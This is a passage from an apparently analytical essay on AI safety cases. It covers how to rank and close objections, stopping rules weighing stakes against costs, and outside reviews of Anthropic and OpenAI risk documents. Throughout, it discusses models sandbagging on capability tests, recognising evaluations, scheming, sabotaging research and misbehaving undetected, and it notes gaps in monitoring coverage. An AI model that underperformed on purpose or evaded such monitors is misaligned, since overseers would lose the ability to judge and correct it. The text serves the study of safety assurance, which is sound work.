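Both can happen, depending on what people had already allowed for. Suppose a board member thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that M is sandbagging. She thinks M is 50 per cent likely to be safe if it is sandbagging and 95 per cent likely if it is not. Her overall confidence is

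0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86.

If the developer shows conclusively that M is not sandbagging, her confidence rises to 0.95. A colleague who had never heard of sandbagging might have started at 0.95, dropped to 0.86 on learning of it, and returned to 0.95 after the developer's answer. He is as confident as he was at the start, but his confidence now rests partly on the developer's evidence.

### Which defeater to investigate first

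A developer with forty defeaters has to start somewhere, and Barrett and colleagues propose an order:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as those that attack a step in the reasoning.
2. Next, take those that would force the widest changes to the argument or the system if they proved correct, because such changes can make other work useless.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

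The score combines the probability *P* that the defeater is correct, the impact *I* of refuting it on confidence in the main claim, and the effort *E* needed to settle it. All three lie between 0 and 1, and the team chooses a weight *w* for each:

score = (*w*ₚ*P* + *w*ᵢ*I*) / (*w*ₑ*E*)

Barrett and colleagues also mention considerations that the score omits. For example, if an expert or a testing facility is available only for a short time, the team should first investigate the defeaters that need it.

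The worked example is a claim about detecting a new kind of cyberattack and shutting the system down within seven days. Objection D1 is that attackers have kept new methods hidden for many weeks. Objection D2 is that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. The claim rests on seven parts, and multiplying invented confidence levels for them gives 0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.9) × (0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.17. Refuting D1 would raise the 0.6 to 0.85, and refuting D2 would raise the second-last figure from 0.8 to 0.9.

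| | D1: attacks stay hidden | D2: managers ignore the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is correct | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Confidence in the claim if refuted | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Impact (increase from 0.17) | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score, with all weights at 1 | 1.38 | 0.85 |

So the team should investigate D1 first. The result is reasonable, but the formula has two faults. Barrett and colleagues introduce the weights partly so that a team with few resources can pay more attention to effort, but the weight for effort divides every score by the same number, so it can't change the ranking. The team could raise *E* to a higher power instead.

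The other fault is that the formula adds probability and impact. A defeater that is 90 per cent likely to be correct but has no impact would score 1.5 if it took as much effort as D1, ahead of D1 itself. Multiplying the two would give it zero. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impacts in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

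The first two steps are more useful for M. O1, O2 and O3 are all objections to a step in the reasoning, so none of them needs a score. If O1 is correct, the developer must design new proxy tasks and repeat the fine-tuning on them, and any sandbagging experiments with the old tasks may be wasted. The developer should settle O1 before O2, even though the board has asked only about O2.

Under the completeness rule, the developer must eventually close every defeater, so the order affects only how much time the developer wastes and how soon it discovers a fatal one. The order matters more after release, because if someone finds several new threats at once, people are exposed to each one until the developer addresses it.

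### A table that is still open

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a full list of defeaters in 2026 for their fictional robotics company and its AI coding agent. The company's argument about scheming combines two approaches. One is that the agent lacks the stealth and awareness of its situation that it would need to sabotage the code. The other is that checks on the code, and physical controls on the robots, would prevent harm if it tried. The list has 18 entries, of which 4 concern the controls, 11 concern inability and 3 concern the structure of the case. These are some of the inability and structural entries:

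| Part of the case | Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The tests of stealth are deliberately less realistic than real use | Open | Moderate |
| Inability | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour | Open | High for the inability argument |
| Inability | Tools, memory and accumulated context could add stealth that the tested model lacked | Open | High |
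| Inability | The claims about stealth and awareness rest on the same method of testing | Open | High |
| Inability | The comparison with humans reverses on two of the five tasks | Open | Moderate |
| Structural | Nobody has derived the target of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm | Open | Moderate |
| Structural | Using the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee | Open | High |

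The first three are close relatives of O1, O2 and O3, which suggests that these objections will come up in most arguments from inability.

One of the 18 entries is out of date because the authors replaced the assumption it challenged with stricter controls. They have not marked any of the other 17 as refuted or accepted, so the case is open under the completeness rule. They present it as a draft and say that an open defeater shows where the case needs more work and is not evidence that it will fail. They also changed the decision the case has to support, from whether the company should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for further work on the controls. An unfinished safety case can be good enough for that decision, because a wrong answer would cost the company money but not injure anyone.

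The inability argument is expected to be dropped from later versions, which would remove 11 entries from the list without anyone answering them. Dropping it is legitimate here because the company can rely on its controls instead. M's developer can't do the same, because M's whole safety case is an argument from inability.

The entry about employees is harder to close. The authors say that more evidence or better arguments cannot resolve it, since nobody can investigate an unforeseeable change. Bloomfield and colleagues allow a flaw to be accepted only if it is "suitably insignificant", but the authors rate this doubt as highly severe. The company might therefore have to claim less, for example by dropping its claim to have identified all the residual risks.

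The labels in the list are also less precise than the procedure requires. One entry is labelled "Addressed, unresolved", although in Assurance 2.0 an addressed defeater is closed. This does little harm in a draft, but a board that read only the word "Addressed" would wrongly conclude that the defeater was closed.

Companies seldom publish whole industrial safety cases, so it is hard to say how many defeaters a typical one has to close. In the study by Viger and colleagues, developers confirmed roughly 43 AI-generated defeaters across two industrial cases. That number gives some idea of how many defeaters an author might face, but not of how many the developers later refuted, addressed or accepted.

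### O1 to O4 on the record

M's developer could close its four objections as follows. The findings are invented.

| Objection | What it challenges | What the developer finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| O1: tasks do not match real attacks | Premise 2, that a system unable to do the tasks could not carry out the attacks | Real attackers use two skills that no task covers | Addressed. The developer adds tasks for both skills, and M fails them |
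| O2: M underperformed on purpose | The step from M's failure to its inability | Fine-tuning restores the full ability of copies trained to underperform | Refuted, with one residual doubt. A model that learned to underperform by itself might differ from the copies |
| O3: later tools will raise M's ability | The step from "could not" to "will not be able to" | Existing tools help M slightly, but nobody can test future ones | Addressed in part. The developer limits its claim to six months and watches for new tools. It accepts the remaining doubt |
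| O4, as an objection to the scores | Premise 3, that M failed the tasks | The machines were online, but M had no access to the scoring files and did not detect the test | Refuted |
| O4, as a danger in itself | Nothing in M's argument | The machines were online | Addressed. The developer adds a claim that testing M endangers nobody, confirms from the logs that M contacted no outside system, and disconnects the machines |

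O4 needs two rows because a defeater has to point at a box in the diagram, and no box in M's argument concerns the safety of the tests. The developer has to add that box before anyone can record the objection properly. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this sometimes, noting that a defeater may reveal a hazard nobody had considered.

Every row now has an outcome, so the developer can tell the board that its safety case is complete, with two residual doubts.

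### Whether the regress ends here

The refutation of O2 is itself an argument, so reviewers can attach defeaters to any part of it and to the developer's replies. Bloomfield and colleagues allow several levels of defeater, with two limits. A reply must raise a new concern because, they say, if a defeater merely denies a claim and the reply merely denies the defeater, "we have achieved nothing". Every branch must also end in evidence, a justified assumption, or an accepted doubt.

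The first limit stops people who only contradict each other, but not a critic who finds a new fault each time, as Govier's critic does. The second limit makes Assurance 2.0 a kind of foundationalism, which raises the usual question of who decides that a branch may end. In the software that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, potential critics decide this by not objecting, because the program treats every step of the argument and every use of evidence as sound unless someone has attached a defeater to it. This moves the burden of proof to the critic, much as Kauffeld's Apparently Good Case does.

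Accepting steps by default when nobody has challenged them is fair if competent people have examined the whole diagram. But the diagram doesn't show which steps anyone has checked. Bloomfield and colleagues considered having reviewers tick each sound step, and chose defeaters instead because a defeater can record why a step is unsound. That is a good reason to use defeaters, but a safety case can use ticks as well. M's board should ask who examined each step, including the steps to which nobody objected.

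Authors can also end a branch by accepting a defeater as a residual risk. The rules then count the defeater's claim as false, so that the conclusion at the top can be true. An accepted objection therefore has the same logical effect in the diagram as a refuted one. For example, the best objection anyone has made to M's safety case is the doubt about models that teach themselves to underperform. If the developer accepts it because another two months of experiments would be expensive, the case closes just as it would if the experiments had succeeded.

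The engineers' main protection against this is the written justification. *Defeater Cards* adds that the record should describe the remaining risk, how the developer will monitor it, and what would make the developer reconsider it. The record should also preserve the exchange of challenges and replies, so a later reviewer can see how strong the objection was. For M, the developer could promise to reopen the question if anyone finds a model that taught itself to underperform and kept doing so after fine-tuning. Bloomfield and Rushby also propose a "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator explains in the first person why the case is sound and what doubts they explored. An evaluator who must sign this statement has more reason to read the accepted doubts closely.

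These measures help only if the board sees the accepted doubts, so the developer should list them separately from the refuted ones. The board, not the developer, should also decide whether to accept them. How large a doubt it may accept depends on the stakes, but it has to consider the doubts together as well as individually. If a safety case contains twenty independent doubts, each with a 1 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is about 18 per cent.

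The completeness rule also covers only recorded defeaters. Each one blocks the safety case until someone deals with it, so a developer in a hurry has a reason not to write them down. *Defeater Cards* warns that poor records make it possible to game an audit and project false confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that a closed case justifies indefeasible confidence only if its authors have also searched for doubts they might have overlooked, and *Assurance 2.0* makes a systematic search part of the method. But Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hazard analysis "can never be declared perfect".

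A developer can make omissions less likely by letting reviewers add defeaters that it cannot delete. The list will still be limited by what the reviewers know at the time.

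## How stakes and costs set the stopping point

M's developer accepted some remaining doubt about sandbagging instead of spending another two months on experiments. Whether that was reasonable depends on how much of a burden the extra work would have been and how much harm the experiments might have prevented. Few people would expect the developer to continue if the worst M could do was deface a few websites, but two months would seem a short delay if M could shut down a country's hospitals.

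### How sure an author must be

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument that the stakes determine how much evidence is enough, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953):

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
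5. Judging how serious a mistake would be is an ethical judgement.
6. So scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work.

Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In Rudner's example, an inspector should be much surer before declaring that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before declaring that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

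Two objections to Rudner's argument are still in dispute. Richard Jeffrey held that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is without accepting or rejecting it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and answered that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct. Isaac Levi held that Rudner confused deciding what to believe with deciding what to do, and that only the second requires value judgements. Henschen argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's later defenders have refuted neither objection. But Levi's objection hardly affects safety cases, because "safe enough to release" is a conclusion about what to do.

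The stakes can also matter long before the conclusion. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin and examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how much cancer there was. Counting too few tumours makes dioxin look safer than it is, and counting too many invites needless regulation. The people who score M's tests face similar choices. If M breaks into the practice network but stops one command short of the hidden string, they could record a failure. But when a real attack could kill people, they should at least tell the board how close M came.

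High stakes make a risk argument harder to dismiss. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He criticises a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering, and argues that anyone who wants to set such a risk aside needs an exceedingly strong case. This reasoning supports calls for an investigation more strongly than calls for a ban.

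### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a way to calculate how much an unanswered objection matters. When a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*)

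Here P(*X*|*A*) is the probability of *X* if *A* is true, and ¬*A* means that *A* is false. The report gives only P(*X*|*A*).

Suppose M's developer claims that the risk of a disaster is one in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if so, a 1 in 100 chance of disaster. The total risk is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a flaw, so even if the developer had claimed that a disaster was impossible, the risk would still be 10 in a million. If the developer halves the chance of a flaw by answering objections, the risk falls to about 6 in a million.

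A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also note that an argument can fail because its background theory is inadequate, because the model built on that theory is inadequate, or because someone made a mistake in the calculations. For M, the theory might be that fine-tuning brings out hidden abilities, the model might be that the proxy tasks represent real attacks, and the calculations might be the test scores. Experts do make such errors. In 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because they had left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

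When a developer claims that a risk is close to zero, almost any mistake that matters will mean the true risk is higher than claimed, although for middling probabilities a mistake could just as easily mean it is lower.

Ord and colleagues also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion and they revise it to one in a million. Even if their method has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, in which case the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure. So an objection can still matter after a critic has cast serious doubt on it. If M's developer is 90 per cent sure that its answer about sandbagging works, the 10 per cent chance that the answer fails may still account for most of the risk.

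### Safety arguments for particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on physics experiments that some people feared could destroy the Earth. One fear was that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might create "strange matter", which would convert the whole planet into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the claimed risk.

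The safety argument did have a flaw. It relied partly on the observation that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that if such collisions did destroy planets, only people on the surviving ones could make this observation. They corrected the argument and found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion still held.

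At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

1. Any black holes would evaporate at once.
2. Stable ones could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which is unlikely on current physics.
3. Even then, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

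According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, a figure of 10⁻²⁰ would have made no practical difference, because the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than either number.

Ord and colleagues then asked how small P(*X*|¬*A*)P(¬*A*), the chance that the argument is flawed and disaster occurs, would have to be. With 6.5 billion people on Earth at the time, it could be no more than about 1.5 in ten million if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. If only one in 10,000 arguments as good as this one had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought this figure too low to assume without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

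The collider's safe record since then is a weak reply to Ord and colleagues, because one would expect it even if the risk had been one in a thousand. A stronger reply is that a gap in a physicist's proof hardly makes a planet-destroying black hole likely, and the flaw in the New York argument turned out to be harmless. M's developer can't rely on this reply to the same extent. Serious cyberattacks happen every year, whereas nobody has ever seen a black hole destroy a planet, so a mistake about M's abilities could more easily be dangerous.

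Giddings and Mangano's method is worth copying. Suppose that M's developer does no more work on O2 and instead adds a second, independent argument that monitoring would stop an attack in time. If that argument has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 2 in a million. Halving the chance of a flaw in the first argument reduced the risk only to 6 in a million. A fairly weak second argument can therefore reduce the risk more than another round of replies about the first, provided that the two are independent.

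### A rule for when to stop

These figures suggest a stopping rule. Let Δ be the amount by which the developer expects to reduce the probability of disaster by answering the next objection, *H* the harm a disaster would do, and *c* the cost of answering, including any harm from delay. The developer should answer as long as

Δ × *H* > *c*.

Suppose each round of answers costs $10 million and halves the remaining chance of a flaw in M's argument. Suppose also that the developer values preventing one death at $10 million, which is close to the figures American regulators use. The first round reduces the risk by 5 in a million, the second by 2.5 in a million, and so on.

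| Deaths in the disaster | Value of the first round | Rounds worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 0 |
| 1 million | $50 million | 3 |
| 100 million | $5 billion | 9 |

So higher stakes extend the duty, but only by a limited amount. If each round is worth half as much as the one before, a disaster a hundred times as deadly justifies only six more rounds. The regress therefore ends in practice, even though critics could always think of another objection. But if each round keeps uncovering serious flaws, the value of further rounds doesn't fall, and the developer has no reason to stop and should doubt the whole argument.

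The rule fails if someone can make *H* as large as they like. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after the case of a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh the money. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry about his principle, but answers that we have to rely on the expertise of the people who raise a concern, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues consider someone who fears that dropping a pencil will end the world. Since nobody knows of a way it could, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two risks cancel out. A critic of M should therefore have to describe how the harm would happen before the developer multiplies its probability by a billion deaths.

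An answer also prevents harm only if it could change what someone does. If the company will release M whatever the two months of experiments show, Δ is zero and the experiments are a waste of money. This is a poor excuse for skipping them, because the company is at fault for refusing to change its plans.

The developer should count the cost of delay only if the release has to wait for the answer, and some experiments can run while other work continues. Patients may lose something if M's release is late, but much of what a company calls the cost of delay is its own lost revenue. The deaths weighed against that revenue would mostly be other people's. A board should therefore ask for the losses to patients and the company's lost revenue separately.

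A developer that stops answering objections because further answers would take too many resources has not shown that its system is safe. The remaining risk could still be far too high, in which case the developer should stop answering objections and not release the system.

### What it would take to rule out scheming

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how hard it would be to make a very strong safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. He proposed a threshold: a company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over its lifetime should be below 0.25 per cent. He guessed this would be roughly acceptable if nobody was under pressure to hurry, and he had some sympathy for a higher figure, such as 1 per cent.

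The main objection that such a safety case must answer is that the AI may be scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15 per cent chance that all the evidence on this would look quite favourable. Even then, he imagined that he would still put the probability of scheming at about 3 per cent. To reach 0.25 per cent, the company would need further evidence or safeguards strong enough to reduce the risk about thirteenfold. (Calculated exactly, the reduction is closer to twelvefold.)

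Much of that reduction might come from control measures, which are meant to prevent harm even if the AI is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was a 40 per cent chance that the company couldn't reduce the risk tenfold and stay competitive, and a 25 per cent chance that it couldn't even manage a fourfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would leave a risk of 0.3 per cent, just above his threshold, while a fourfold one would leave 0.75 per cent, which would meet only the looser limit of 1 per cent. The company would also have to protect the system from theft by the most capable governments. Overall, he thought AI companies had less than a 20 per cent chance of making such safety cases if they built this kind of AI within four years.

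At these stakes, the stopping rule justifies an enormous effort. Reducing the risk from 3 to 0.25 per cent would prevent about 110 million expected deaths if a catastrophe killed half of the world's 8 billion people. Greenblatt notes that about 0.7 per cent of people die each year, which is 56 million. If the new AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, 5.6 million more people would die for each year of delay, and the company could spend almost twenty years on its answers before the delay did more harm than good. This calculation is very rough and leaves out future generations, whose loss would justify an even longer delay.

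Yet Greenblatt does not think that a relatively responsible company should pause until it can make such a safety case. Less careful competitors would continue, and the responsible company could use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs. If so, pausing would prevent much less harm than the calculation suggests, and might even increase the total risk.

This reasoning may be correct for one company, but it is dangerous as a general excuse. As Greenblatt expects, the leaders of less responsible companies will reason the same way. Each company could then use the others as a reason to stop answering objections, even though all of them together would have good reason to continue. Someone outside the company should judge whether it is more careful than its rivals. A government or an agreement between companies could also remove the excuse by holding them all to the same standard.

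A company that goes ahead because it thinks the alternative is worse should not call the result a safety case. It would be more honest to give the board that reason and say that the risk is 3 per cent and the objection about scheming remains unanswered. Greenblatt likewise thinks that analysing the risk is often more useful than writing a safety case if development will probably continue anyway.

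### When more answers make a case worse

Adler's argument concerned the author's time, but extra answers can also weaken a case that was already good enough. The philosopher Daniel Cohen studied this kind of failure in *Arguments that Backfire* (2005). People sometimes find a conclusion less believable after hearing someone argue for it, even though, logically, a bad argument should leave the conclusion no less credible than before. If M's developer writes six pages about the screenshot of M's supposed confession, a board member may reasonably wonder why it needed so many. Cohen still regards some ways of raising doubts as an integral part of arguing well, so he does not conclude that authors should avoid raising them.

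Critics can also raise too many objections. Cohen, in *Evaluating arguments and making meta-arguments*, praises opponents who raise all the objections that should be raised, "but no more". He also describes an audience that may reasonably reject an argument even after its author has answered every objection. For example, you can be sure that a subtle proof that 1 equals 0 contains a mistake even if you can't find it. A board that has good independent reason to think M is dangerous could treat M's safety case the same way. The developer should then address that reason, because more replies to individual objections would not help.

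Experiments give some idea of how audiences react to objections. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined many studies in a 1999 meta-analysis, which *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises. The studies compared messages that ignored opposing arguments with "two-sided" messages that discussed them:

| Two-sided message | Number of studies | Average effect on persuasion (*r*) |
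|---|---|---|
| Mentions opposing arguments and refutes them | 42 | .08 |
| Mentions opposing arguments without refuting them | 65 | −.05 |

These correlations are small. If messages persuade half of their audience on average, an *r* of .08 means that the message with refutations persuades about 54 per cent and the one without persuades about 46 per cent. An *r* of −.05 means that the message that only mentions the objections persuades about 47.5 per cent and the one that ignores them persuades about 52.5 per cent. An author cannot rely on the averages either. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices. The average effect of a choice was typically only about .10, and the option that worked better on average did not consistently work better in individual studies.

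The results suggest that writers become slightly more persuasive when they answer objections well and slightly less persuasive when they raise objections they can't answer. This gives a developer a slight incentive to hide its remaining doubts. But the studies measured whether messages persuaded people, not whether people were right to be persuaded, and showing the board those doubts is worth losing a few percentage points of persuasiveness.

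### Probabilities an author can tune

The main objection to all these calculations is that the probabilities are guesses, and the developer can choose guesses that give the answer it wants. In the example with 1 million deaths, three rounds of answers were worth paying for. If the developer says that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and that the chance of a flaw causing disaster is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the first round is worth only $500,000 and the developer need not do any. Few board members could tell which figures were right.

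The American space shuttle program shows that this danger is real. In 1986, the *Challenger* exploded and killed its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that the cold might damage its seals. Price recounts that NASA's management told the official inquiry it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked the agency's engineers, they estimated the risk at around 1 in 100.

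Price's general reply to the complaint about guesswork is that the probabilities used in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and decision-makers have to work with them whenever doing nothing is itself a choice. M's board is in that position, so it has to make estimates, but that doesn't mean it should trust the developer's.

One improvement is to use ranges. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a flaw between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance of disaster if there is one between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The value of the first round is then between $500,000 and $5 billion. Even a range this wide settles some cases. A test that costs $100,000 and would achieve as much as a full round is worth doing at both ends of the range. A round that costs $10 million is worth doing at the top of the range but not at the bottom, so the board's decision depends on figures nobody knows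 well. The board should find out more about them before it accepts the developer's wish to stop.

Greenblatt also thinks that even experts two to four times as optimistic as he is would not expect to rule out scheming confidently. A quarter of his 3 per cent is 0.75 per cent, which is still three times his threshold.

The board can also get estimates from people who don't benefit from a low estimate. Outsiders could look at how often earlier safety cases turned out to have serious flaws, as Ord and colleagues did with retracted papers. Such records are a crude guide to a new kind of system, but the developer can't adjust them in its own favor.

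Another method is the Delphi procedure, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own. Because the answers are usually anonymous, a junior engineer can disagree with a senior manager without embarrassment. Barrett and colleagues used a version with copies of GPT-4o-mini in place of the experts. They point out that others can repeat this version, which is hard with a human panel. But whoever runs it chooses the model and words the questions, so an outside reviewer should run it too.

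Better estimates may not reassure the board. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case fragment with seven independent parts, all of which had to hold. To be 95 per cent confident in the fragment, they needed to be about 99.3 per cent confident in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, especially about future events, and harder still for a complete safety case. If M's board could be only 95 per cent confident in the developer's argument, the chance of a flaw would be 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, and the total risk would be about 500 in a million instead of 11.

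## What developers and reviewers have done with foreseeable objections

Since October 2025, AI developers have published several documents that resemble M's safety case, and outside reviewers have published objections to some of them. Readers can therefore check which objections developers raise themselves, which they leave open, and which they miss until someone else points them out.

### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

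In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that one of its models, if misaligned, would act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by sabotaging the safety research it was helping with. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that the model could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. Monitoring and security provided further protection.

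Anthropic asked an internal team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its pilot sabotage risk report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope. With a stated scope, developers don't have to start again after every minor update, and readers can tell when the old argument no longer applies.

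METR broadly agreed with the conclusion but had reservations about the method. Its reviewers thought that techniques like Anthropic's would be insufficient once models could subvert the evaluations. They also had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of their questions in good faith, and did not expect the process to work against a developer that was trying to game it. In effect, METR raised O2 (that M underperformed on purpose) as an objection to reports Anthropic had not yet written.

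Anthropic published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The newsletter Savvymonk lists several gaps that Anthropic acknowledged in its safeguards. Automatic monitors did not cover every internal use of the model or any use by outside customers. Nobody had tested the monitoring system end to end, and Anthropic had made only a modest effort to find out whether employees reliably report bad behaviour. One monitor flagged roughly 10,000 actions a week. Spending five minutes on each would take about 21 full-time employees, so a critic could reasonably ask how many flags anyone reads.

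METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers two versions of the report, one from 11 February and one that Anthropic sent on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later one. It found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. According to an automated summary on PulseAugur, METR's two main disagreements were that Opus 4.6 may have recognised some tests of its alignment, which would make good results less reassuring, and that it may have misbehaved without being detected.

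Both disagreements weaken the evidence without overturning the conclusion, and METR still agreed that the risk was low. This is partly because of how Anthropic worded its conclusion. "Very low but not negligible" can still be true despite objections that would refute M's claim that it *cannot* carry out a serious attack. But the wording gives no threshold, so readers can't tell how much weaker the evidence would have to be for Anthropic to change its conclusion.

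### Risk Reports under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in February 2026 and requires regular Risk Reports covering the company's models together. In the first report, Anthropic assessed several categories of catastrophic risk and said it was concentrating on a small number of particularly salient ones. An outsider could object to this selection before reading any of the arguments, since Anthropic lists no defeaters for dangers it did not select.

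METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes two objections to the section on automated research, which concerns the danger that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that people lose control of it. One objection is about a survey. METR's own research had shown how difficult it is to get well-calibrated answers to similar surveys. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them about 19 per cent slower. Programmers with today's tools might be much faster, but the experiment is a good reason not to rely on their own estimates.

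The other objection is that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. If AI did 90 per cent of the work in no time and people did the remaining 10 per cent at their usual speed, research would go ten times faster, even though AI could not do it alone. So evidence that a model can't replace researchers does not rule out a dangerous acceleration of their work.

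This objection is about a missing step in the argument, and someone could have found it without private data by asking what the argument assumes. Anthropic presumably had capable people looking for such gaps, yet it did not address this one. That is some evidence that authors need outside critics even for objections they could have found themselves.

METR published one review of the report as it stood on 27 April 2026 and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It also noted that the report's claims covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. This is useful because a reviewer's approval of one version can easily give readers too much confidence in the next.

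In April 2026, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. The approval power matters because a developer that could choose its own critics might avoid the ones most likely to find a serious problem. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has separate rules for choosing reviewers, the timing of reviews, what reviewers may see and what their reviews should contain.

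### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Anthropic's reports are about finished models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model receives rewards for good results. This follows the older engineering practice that Feakins and colleagues recommend, in which developers begin the safety argument while they can still change the system.

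OpenAI's post contains guidelines and is not a safety case for any particular model. The Indian Express points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the use of models inside and outside the company. Within that scope, OpenAI anticipates several objections, including a version of O2. It recommends that developers track whether a model recognises tests and set levels of recognition that block further progress. It also recommends that they keep agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. This helps when only M's developer can find a damaging transcript, because the developer at least can't delete it.

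The guidelines' most direct answer to the problem of foreseeable objections is a "dissent report". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the post, it works as follows:

1. The training team completes its safety case.
2. Someone other than its authors looks for holes in it and writes an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the safety case, and each of them can veto the training run.

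Step 3 makes the duty to respond a company rule. The veto in step 4 helps enforce it, since a leader who finds the response evasive can stop the run. But the reviewers mentioned (a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist) all work for OpenAI. Zvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power.

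He also wants OpenAI to count any intended or attempted misbehaviour by a model as an incident, even if the safeguards stop it or the model gives up for strategic reasons. This seems right, because a developer that counts only successful misbehaviour learns nothing from the attempts its safeguards happened to block. He also worries about "the enumeration pattern" in OpenAI's treatment of residual risks, presumably because a complete list of known risks still omits the ones nobody has thought of. The completeness rule in Assurance 2.0 has the same limit.

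### A sketch that lists its own unproved assumptions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has published a very different kind of document. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The developer would train the agent through debate, in which one AI system defends an answer, another looks for flaws, and a judge decides who won. The safety case makes four claims:

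1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. Being good at debating means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while the company uses it.
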